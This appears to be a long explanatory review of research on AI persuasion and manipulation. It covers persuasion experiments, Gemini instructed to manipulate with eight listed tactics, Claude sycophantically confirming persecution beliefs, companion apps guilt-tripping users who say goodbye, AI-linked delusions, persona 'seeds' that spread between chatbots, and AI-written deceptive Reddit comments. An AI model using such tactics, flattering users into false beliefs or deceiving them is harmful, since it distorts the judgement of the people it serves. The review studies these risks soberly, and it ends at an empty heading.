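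The researchers gave the models eight different instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, 27 per cent more than the 8.34 for the plain instruction to be persuasive. Two approaches with a good reputation among psychologists, appealing to the listener's own moral values and "deep canvassing" (which relies on sympathetic questions and personal stories), did worse than the plain instruction.

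Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The average correlation between the number of claims and the persuasive effect was 0.76, but the plausible range was wide, from 0.05 to 0.99.

When the models made more claims, they often made more false ones. An automated checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of 466,769 claims accurate. But the instruction to use facts lowered the accuracy of the newer GPT-4o from 78 to 62 per cent and, in one study, that of GPT-4.5 from 70 to 56 per cent. The researchers estimated that combining all the most effective settings would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that nearly 30 per cent of the claims would be false.

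The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of good ones.

### Voters in three countries

People might hold on to a favourite candidate more firmly than to an opinion about policy. Hause Lin and colleagues tested this in a study published in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, 2,306 Americans reported before the 2024 election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked with a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. The chatbot had instructions to be respectful, stick to facts and acknowledge the voter's views.

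Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, and Harris supporters moved just over two points towards Trump. Similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points. The American shifts may have been smaller because people had already been hearing about Trump for nine years, but the experiment can't confirm that.

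Arguments about policy worked better than arguments about character. Nature Asia reports that chatbots supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, despite their instructions. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai worry that gaps in the models' information could spread errors unevenly. Fact-checking also misses some misleading claims. David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, told AIhub in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that accurate claims can still mislead by omission.

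### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders, which neither of the previous two studies did. Its four experiments included 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. Listeners rated one of ten statements about British policy, then exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes. Nobody told them whether the partner was a person or one of six AI models.

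| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paid volunteers | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which issues to argue, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Even so, no individual debater's estimated effect reached the AI average.

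Later, 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any moment. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by one point, which could be chance, and the AI's was still about four points higher.

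The AI lost its entire lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. With the restrictions, its claims fell from about 37 a conversation to 12. Listeners felt they had learned less and heard weaker arguments. Their ratings of how well the AI understood them also fell, but only about half as much.

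This is consistent with the idea that AI is more persuasive because it supplies more information, but doesn't prove it. The slow version also conversed less fluently, and a shorter message may look less authoritative whatever it contains. Whether listeners thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

Among people who had opposed the statement at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of humans. The difference sounds much more dramatic than a lead of five or six points, for the same reason that Groups A and B differ in the first table. Some of the 48 per cent would also have changed their answer after a chat about something else, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48 per cent figure alone.

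The format was somewhat unfamiliar to the human persuaders. Champion debaters normally speak to judges, and fundraisers usually meet people face to face. The software also stopped everyone from pasting in prepared text, and stopped the humans from typing while they waited for a reply. The result is strong evidence about typed conversation with strangers, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that friends, doctors and experienced salespeople might do better.

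In the last of the four experiments, listeners could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told it to explain what a donation achieves, an approach that earlier work on political action had favoured. Donations of real money are better evidence of persuasion than ratings, but most people can give 20 pence without being fully convinced.

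The team contacted the listeners again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The listeners in the charity experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after the first, and the earlier conversation no longer had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

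Some changes in belief last longer. In the 2025 *Science* study, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that talking with an AI reduced belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the reduction lasted at least two months. People who give up a conspiracy theory may hear fewer arguments for returning to it than people who change their minds about immigration.

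### Tailored messages

The machines in *Ex Machina* and the *Mission: Impossible* films succeed because they know their targets. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed to provide the strongest experimental support for this idea. In the experiment, 900 Americans debated topics such as school uniforms for ten minutes, against another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, job status and political affiliation.

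With this information, GPT-4 had 81.2 per cent higher odds than an ordinary human opponent of producing greater agreement. This means that GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two in 64.4 per cent (1.812 / 2.812) of the cases where they differed, not that it persuaded 64.4 per cent of people.

That comparison changes two things at once, since the opponent is both a machine and better informed. Isolating the value of the information requires comparing GPT-4 with it to GPT-4 without it. The paper originally reported a significant difference between the two, but in *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported a mistake in the calculation. The estimate is still a 48.7 per cent improvement in the odds, but the margin of error runs from slightly worse to more than twice as good (P = 0.07), so personal information may have helped a lot or hardly at all.

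In their much larger 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising messages, including training models on people's politics and their own explanations of their views. Personalising added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. However, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2024 that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive.

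Sample size explains part of the disagreement. As a standard rule of thumb, a study needs about 16s²/d² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d points, where s is the standard deviation of the ratings. If s is 20, detecting a gain of 0.43 points takes about 35,000 people per group. A small study can detect only a large effect, and will sometimes find one by chance.

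The experiments also differed in how much the model could say. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so its choice of argument mattered a great deal. A model that makes 25 or 37 claims will probably include one that suits the listener, even without any information about them. Listeners also reveal their views as they talk, and even an unpersonalised chatbot can respond to those views. Age and party are a poor substitute for the kind of knowledge Samantha has in *Her*, and none of these experiments gave a model months of somebody's private conversations.

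### Hostile posts in the feed

In a paper published in *Science* in November 2025, a team led by Tiziano Piccardi and Martin Saveski tested whether a social media feed could divide people with thousands of ordinary sentences, as Alexander's fictional scissor statement does with one. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds for ten days without the company's cooperation.

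A language model scored posts for hostility towards the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. A browser extension then moved these posts down some users' feeds in one experiment and made them more prominent in another. The control groups' feeds kept their usual order. Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the opposing party from 0 to 100. Those who saw less hostility became about two points warmer than the control group, and those who saw more became about two points colder. The effects were similar for Republicans and Democrats.

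According to the researchers, Americans' feelings about the other party had cooled by roughly two points over three years. A two-point effect is still small, and nobody knows whether it would have grown over a year or worn off within a week. An earlier experiment, on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, replaced the usual ranking with a chronological one for three months and found no detectable effect on polarisation. But that change affected every kind of post, while the extension picked out the hostile ones.

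People wrote all the posts and the AI only sorted them, so this is the closest experimental match for the "context" that the Patriots want to control in *Metal Gear Solid 2*. This method also needs no persuasive conversation, because people were going to look at the feed anyway.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding

Most of these experiments count any change of opinion, even one caused by a good argument. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind counted attempts at manipulation separately from changes in belief and behaviour. In their experiments, Gemini 3 Pro pursued a hidden goal with instructions either to manipulate people or not to deceive anyone.

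To measure attempts, another AI model searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- turning people against an outside group
- casting doubt on the person's surroundings
- casting doubt on the person's own perceptions
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

Gemini used at least one of these tactics in 30.3 per cent of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a goal to pursue.

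The version instructed to manipulate gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other version, but was not nearly three times as successful. On public policy, both versions generally changed people more than information cards did, with no detectable difference between the two. In the financial task, where people divided money between a safe fund and a risky one, the manipulative version was better only at strengthening a view people already held. On health, it reversed more people's preferences than either the other version or the cards. The version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a health preference.

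People changed their minds less often when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more often when it attacked an outside group or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations. For example, a model might resort to guilt because the listener is already resisting, which would make guilt look less effective than it is.

Google DeepMind (2026) describes the work as a simulation of misuse, so the 30 per cent rate does not show how Gemini treats ordinary users. Whether a model attempts manipulation also depends heavily on the situation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested leading models in several settings and found that none had a stable tendency to manipulate. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for things such as joining extremist groups. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models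 almost always refused, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. The test had no human listeners, so it measured only whether the models would attempt to persuade.

Flattery, the method of Asimov's Herbie, may not change opinions directly. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people talk aloud with a model about feminism. The model flattered or accommodated nearly everyone, but how much it did so was not associated with how far their opinions changed, though it did affect how they experienced the conversation. A pleasant chatbot might still gain influence because people return to it, which an experiment with one conversation can't detect.

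### Warnings, rivals and other missing conditions

Participants in these studies are mostly paid volunteers from online panels, who generally have to complete several exchanges with a chatbot before they receive their payment. Outside a study, someone who is bored can end the conversation. People who never volunteer for such studies may also respond differently from those who do.

Because participants consented to the experiments, it is hard to know whether the results overstate or understate how persuasive AI would be elsewhere. The voters in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia points out, which might have made them more guarded. But people in a university study may also reasonably expect its chatbot to be honest, which would make them less guarded. An operator who concealed a chatbot's purpose would prompt neither reaction, but ethics rules make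 this difficult to test fully.

Some researchers have tested warnings. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people talking with a manipulative chatbot moved an average of 15.3 points towards its goal, while those who saw notices during the conversation identifying its tactics moved 3.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a short general warning beforehand gave people some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT had less success correcting misconceptions about economics when people thought it was politically biased.

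In earlier research, only labelling a message as AI-generated has not had this effect. A warning seems to help more when it gives people a reason to distrust what they are hearing. It can also lead them to reject a well-supported view, as in the economics experiment, where the chatbot argued for the position most economists hold. In any case, someone running a covert campaign won't include a warning.

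The most important thing these experiments leave out is the opposing side. In the standard design, participants hear one side for ten minutes and then give their opinion. Before an election, real voters also hear from the other party, relatives and the evening news, and some of these sources will have noticed the false claims. This exposure may partly explain why the persuasive effect declines sharply over five to ten months, though forgetting would produce the same pattern.

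### The dispute over superhuman persuasion

In October 2023 Sam Altman wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which might lead to very strange outcomes. Early research gave some support to the idea that more capable models are more persuasive. Anthropic reported in 2024 that each new generation of its models wrote more persuasive arguments than the one before. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) showed that even fixed messages from a model could shift opinions on divisive subjects such as an assault weapons ban.

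Sceptics had evidence too. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* found that persuasiveness rose less and less as models got bigger. Political scientists have long known that votes are hard to change. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections, and their best estimate of its average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people greatly overestimate how gullible others are, and that people judge what they hear by what they already believe and who is telling them.

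Altman's forecast has come true in a narrow sense. In the 2026 experiments, AI was more persuasive than every class of human the researchers tested, including world champions, in typed conversations with strangers. The earlier doubts based on single messages also look weaker, since conversation with a model was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a fixed message in the 2025 *Science* study. People who initially disagreed with the position being argued changed their views more than the average participant, partly because they started further from it.

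"Superhuman" can also mean able to talk almost anybody into almost anything, as the Entity can for most of two films. The measured effects were far weaker. About half of the people who initially opposed the statement still didn't support it after 14 minutes with the AI, and most of the average effect later disappeared.

It is less clear whether AI will keep getting more persuasive as it becomes more capable. The advantage in 2026 seems to have come from speed and volume, and people can read only so fast. Persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling added about the same amount. A more capable model might choose its claims better or discover a different approach, and these experiments give no basis for predicting that. So far, a model's size has predicted its persuasiveness less well than its post-training has.

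The sceptics' argument about attention has barely been tested, because the experiments pay participants for their attention. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, if 2 per cent of a country's adults sit through a conversation that moves them by a lasting 1.9 points, the national average moves by 0.04 points. An advertisement that moves people by only 0.1 points but reaches everyone has a larger effect on the average. Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with about $100 by conventional methods, but that the conventional methods were much easier to expand.

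Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that quietly biased its own chatbot wouldn't have to pay its users to listen, and it could try to persuade them each time they came back. No experiment has yet measured the effect of a year of such conversations.

### Persuasion in the developers' safety frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: persuasion, cybersecurity, biological and other weapons, and models acting on their own. At the highest of its four levels for persuasion, a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, much as WOTAN does. In 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o at the second-lowest level for persuasion.

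In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would address the risk through its rules for how models should behave, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. There is a reasonable case for this, since the harm from a persuasive model comes from how people use it, and a threshold is hard to set when even the worst test result is a shift of some points on a scale. The disadvantage is that rules about use don't commit a company to measuring a model's persuasiveness before release. The preprint of the *Science* study, which gave evidence of how much post-training could increase persuasiveness, came out three months later.

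Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. It set a threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. The manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's safety documents that November came from Akbulut and colleagues' methods, and the company judged that the model had not reached the threshold. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as one of the four risks that makers of the most advanced models should assess.

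In its 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of the company's commitments, saying that nobody yet understood this ability well enough.

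## What has been observed in AI systems in use

Anthropic has since studied how its own chatbot, Claude, influences people in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Nobody recruited these users, chose their topics or paid them to keep talking, so the study avoids several weaknesses of the persuasion experiments. But it has no control group, so it can't show what these people would have thought or done without Claude.

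### A million and a half conversations

The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment. They say a conversation disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly convince this person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking jobs above wildlife when they don't really think so, or draft a public comment that they submit even though it doesn't express their view.

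Transcripts rarely reveal a person's real values, so the study mostly measures the potential for these harms. For example, the researchers rated the potential to distort beliefs as severe when the chatbot confirmed a delusion or made things up. They also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
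|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076 per cent, about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048 per cent, about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018 per cent, about 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 |

The rates varied widely by subject. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three harms, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development.

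In these conversations, Claude most often agreed too readily with what the user already believed, and it rarely invented false information. In some of the worst cases, it used words such as "CONFIRMED" with users who thought relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. Users usually asked for this agreement and then built on it. In most conversations that distorted beliefs, the problem grew as the conversation went on. Some people ended relationships because of what they had come to believe, and most expressed no regret.

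Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. This assumes that other chatbots behave like Claude and attract similar users, which they may not. The measurements are also approximate. AI models rated the conversations, and over 95 per cent of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. The researchers also saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow one person across several conversations.

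In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations rated by users, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users gave lower ratings when they regretted what they had done. A company that trained a model only to earn good ratings could therefore reinforce harmful agreement unintentionally. Anthropic does not rely on ratings alone, and when the researchers tested one of the models it uses to score replies during training, that model neither encouraged nor discouraged these replies overall.

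Nothing in the study suggests that anyone intended the harm, but the study can't show how common deliberate attacks are because the researchers excluded conversations in which the user had malicious aims.

### Chatbots that object to goodbyes

Companion apps sell friendship or romance with a chatbot, and most make more money the longer people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited apps and ran experiments on people to examine what happens when a user tries to leave.

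In the audit, GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with a chatbot. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times in each of six apps. No ordinary users took part, although the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells".

Two coders counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it complained that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The share of manipulative replies was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai, 13.5 for Chai and zero for Flourish, a wellness app run as a public benefit corporation. The widely quoted average of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish, and the average for all six apps is 31 per cent.

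In three collections of real conversations between people and chatbots, one of them from Flourish, the share containing a farewell ranged from 11.5 to 23.2 per cent. If users of the five commercial apps said goodbye as often, they would meet one of these replies in roughly 4 to 9 per cent of conversations.

The audit recorded what the apps wrote, but not whether it kept people talking. To test this, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie gave a randomly chosen reply, and people could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

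| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| A plea that she exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

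The paper reports an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but this amounted to only 82 extra seconds. People stayed because they were curious or angry, and there was no evidence that guilt or enjoyment kept them there. In a sample of those who wrote back after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even when the chatbot had described grabbing them.

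Part of the effect may not depend on manipulation, because an unfinished remark invites an answer from anybody, while the polite goodbye closed the conversation. A neutral question would have been a useful further comparison. Participants had also talked with Jessie for only 15 minutes, so the experiment can't show how guilt affects someone who has talked with the same companion for a year. In a final experiment, the tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and criticise it to others, which may limit the tactics' commercial value.

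Outsiders can't easily tell whether the companies intended this. Flourish sent no such messages, which fits the theory that commercial motives matter, but a model could also have learned to imitate clingy lovers from romantic fiction or from the characters that users write for some of the apps. A manager might have asked only for longer conversations without ever seeing the messages that produced them.

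### Delusions and the loop that may feed them

A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite good evidence against it. Tech Edition's *AI chatbots linked to rise in delusional thinking, report warns* describes the case of Adam Hourican, a 52-year-old former civil servant in Northern Ireland who began talking to xAI's chatbot Grok for comfort after his cat died. Within weeks, he came to believe that people from xAI were on their way to kill him, and he waited for them at three in the morning with a hammer and a knife.

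Doctors call a loss of contact with reality psychosis, and delusions are one of its main symptoms. "AI psychosis" is a popular name for cases like this, not a medical diagnosis. The usual explanation is a loop involving a sycophantic chatbot, a long conversation and a vulnerable user:

1. Someone who is grieving, lonely, manic or short of sleep raises a strange idea, perhaps only as a question.
2. The chatbot agrees and elaborates, partly because its training rewarded replies that people liked.
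3. The person takes the agreement as independent confirmation and comes back with a stronger version of the idea.
4. The chatbot's next reply builds on the earlier conversation, and sometimes on a stored memory of previous ones, so the idea becomes the starting point.
5. The person sleeps less and sees less of anyone who might disagree.

Psych News' *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda* similarly describes how mirroring, flattery and persistent memory can turn fragile ideas into fixed beliefs. The escalating conversations in Anthropic's study fit the middle steps of this process.

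An example with invented numbers shows why the third step matters. Suppose someone thinks an idea has a 1 in 100 chance of being true. They assume the chatbot would agree nine times in ten if the idea were true, but only three times in ten if it were false. Each agreement then triples the odds, and after five the idea seems 71 per cent likely. But if the chatbot would have agreed just as often with a false idea, the five agreements provide no evidence and the chance is still 1 in 100.

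In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model agree with users excessively. In a statement quoted in *ChatGPT Prime, "an immortal spiritual being in synthetic form"*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become overly supportive but disingenuous. Before the withdrawal, one user easily got the model to endorse the claim that he was a prophet. OpenAI evidently didn't want this, but its way of measuring success had helped to cause it.

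The more detailed medical reports show how difficult it is to identify a cause. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. She recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication but relapsed three months later, after stopping it, restarting the stimulant and continuing to use chatbots intensively. The chatbot probably shaped what she believed, but the case can't show whether she would have become ill without it.

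In *Manipulating minds*, written for the American research institute RAND, Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer looked at these cases to ask whether an enemy could use chatbots to cause psychosis on purpose and on a large scale. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that they found 49 documented cases. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, most of the people had earlier mental health conditions, but some didn't. RAND thought near-term effects on important security jobs were unlikely, and was more concerned about targeted manipulation and future systems.

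Forty-nine cases aren't enough to calculate a rate, because most people who become deluded never appear in a newspaper or medical journal, and journalists choose the most dramatic stories. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. With 800 million users, that is 560,000 people a week. But about 1 person in 300 has schizophrenia, so a group of 800 million would include over two and a half million people with that illness alone.

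New cases would also occur by coincidence. A 2019 review of international research found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder a year for every 100,000 people. At that rate, more than 200,000 of ChatGPT's users would become psychotic for the first time each year even if it had no effect on anyone. Some would happen to be using it heavily at the time, and others would be using it heavily because they were already becoming ill. To distinguish these cases from any that a chatbot caused, researchers would need to follow a large group of users from before they fell ill and record their sleep, drug use and chatbot habits.

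### Charlotte

Someone can also lose their judgement for a while without becoming deluded. In January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, a software engineer who studied AI safety described this happening to him in a post on LessWrong. The Cognitive Revolution later read the post to its listeners in *Mind Hacked by AI*. The engineer had sneered at people who took chatbots seriously. Then, on Character.AI, he created Charlotte, "an AGI designed to provide the ultimate GFE" (a human-level AI that offered the experience of having a girlfriend).

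He had expected flattery, but Charlotte recognised his sarcasm and answered back. They talked for hours about identity and free will. Charlotte asked whether it was ethical to keep her imprisoned for his entertainment, and he felt too guilty to dismiss the question. He began to plan a better system that could remember all their conversations. He had seen *Ex Machina* and *Her* and knew how language models worked, but neither the films nor the knowledge helped him much.

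He restarted the conversation, and Charlotte cheerfully described manipulating people to create a world ruled by AI. He realised that the model was producing a villain from popular culture, and he recovered. He also acknowledged that he had been depressed after a bad year and had just come out of a relationship.

The account is one man's memory of a few days, and he came away with an embarrassing story but mentions no lasting harm. It suggests that people can be attracted by more than agreement. This man valued being contradicted, and a model that adapts to its users can also learn to contradict them. The plan for world domination appeared only because he asked a fictional character about her goals, so it is poor evidence that the model had one.

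### Prompts that spread a persona

In September 2025, Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* described chatbot characters that users try to pass on to other people. Lopez had looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found that from early April 2025 a growing number of people, mostly users of GPT-4o, began announcing that their AI had "awakened". These personas wrote about spirals, recursion and their own consciousness. Users posted the personas' manifestos and often came to post about little else.

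Some users also shared two kinds of text that could reproduce a persona. A "seed" is a short prompt that makes another chatbot behave the same way. A "spore" is a longer file that preserves one particular persona, so a user can recreate it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked. Some manifestos were also meant to get into the training data of future models.

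This is the nearest reported counterpart of the self-spreading messages in fiction, but it spreads only if one person chooses to post the seed and another chooses to paste it into a chatbot. The seed then changes the chatbot's behaviour, and any effect on the second user comes from the conversation that follows, not from reading the seed.

The timing also casts doubt on how much of the growth came from copying. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, Lopez's March 2026 update, reports that the personas usually seemed to appear spontaneously, without a seed. About 30 per cent of users began a project such as spreading seeds or starting a forum. Roughly half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped this kind of posting after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, though the company soon restored it for paying users. So the outbreak may have come less from users copying one another than from many people using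 the same model.

The sample has serious limits. Lopez could find only people who posted publicly, and people with a private, harmless attachment to a chatbot have less reason to post. In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez counts 115 recorded cases and guesses that the true total is somewhere between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. Lopez names psychedelic drugs, heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but had no comparison group, and people who post in forums about conscious machines may be unusual in these ways anyway.

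Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it harms the user, and judges that most do, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Full psychosis was uncommon. A reader objected that users might simply be making a misguided attempt to help what they believe is a conscious being. Lopez replied that many were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged.

Another commenter described months of eating little, with boundless energy and grand ideas, and called the episode a "Snow Crash", after Stephenson's novel. Someone else replied that these were symptoms of ordinary mania.

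Commentators also disagree about whether the personas want anything. Lopez finds it significant that so many personas write about the same fears and rights. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026) praises Lopez's research but objects that these reports aren't independent, because the models share training data and users copy from each other. *Persona Parasitology* asks what the comparison with parasites predicts and accepts that the comparison fails in important ways.

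A biological parasite doesn't need intentions to spread. The people who posted seeds did intend to spread them, but most seem to have thought they were doing good, so most of these cases don't count as memetic attacks, which require an intent to harm. One possible exception is a user whose seeds contained explicit instructions to overwrite the reader's whole view of reality.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

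Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich deliberately deceived users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They used AI to write more than 1,700 comments there without telling the users or the moderators. Some comments contained false claims that the writer was a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

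Users of this forum can award a "delta" to a commenter who changes their mind. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that between 9 and 18 per cent of the AI's comments earned one, compared with about 3 per cent for ordinary users. The most successful version guessed the poster's age, sex, politics and other details from their earlier posts. Its success rate was 18 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for a version without this information, so personalisation again seems to have added little.

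These figures haven't been peer reviewed, and the researchers decided not to publish the paper after the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The comparison was rough, because many ordinary users make only quick remarks. The forum also attracts people willing to change their minds. Readers may have been persuaded by the invented lives as much as by the arguments, since a survivor's supposed experience counts as evidence in a discussion about rape.

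The researchers argued that the work was important for understanding misuse, that they had checked every comment before posting it, and that telling users about the experiment would have spoiled it. The moderators replied that nobody had consented, that the comments broke forum rules, and that other researchers had studied AI persuasion without deceiving the forum's users. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university formally warned the lead researcher.

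The researchers intended to deceive people, though this was not an attempt to injure anyone's mind. Under Akbulut and colleagues' distinction, deceiving people is a harm in itself, whatever the outcome.

### Influence operations and their reach

Governments and companies that run covert campaigns usually intend to mislead people and often to harm a rival. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five such campaigns that had used its models, run from Russia, China and Iran and by a commercial firm in Israel. It rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay in one community on one platform, to 6, for a campaign that provokes a government response or a call to violence. None scored above 2, and although the campaigns had produced plenty of text, few real people seemed to be reading it.

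In April 2025, Anthropic described a more elaborate commercial operation, in which a firm selling political influence to several clients used Claude to run over 100 fake social media accounts. Claude wrote comments and decided when each account should comment, like or share a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but nothing they posted went viral, and the interactions don't show that anyone changed their mind.

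AI can still make propaganda easier to produce. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a website with links to Russia that began using AI to rewrite news articles in 2023. They reported in 2025 that the site's output had more than doubled, though this doesn't necessarily mean that more people read it. Survey participants who read the articles found them about as persuasive as the site's earlier ones.

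Plans for such operations can sound much more like fiction. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, about a system for creating realistic fake people and tailoring propaganda to individuals. The company had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the United States Congress. The documents are evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to do or sell, but don't measure any effect on American opinion.

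Most of what the public knows about how many people these operations reach comes from the ones that were detected. A successful operation might stay hidden, and AI companies can't easily see campaigns that run on freely available models. The low scores are therefore good evidence that using AI doesn't guarantee an audience, but weaker evidence that no operation has found one.

### An agent with fake identities

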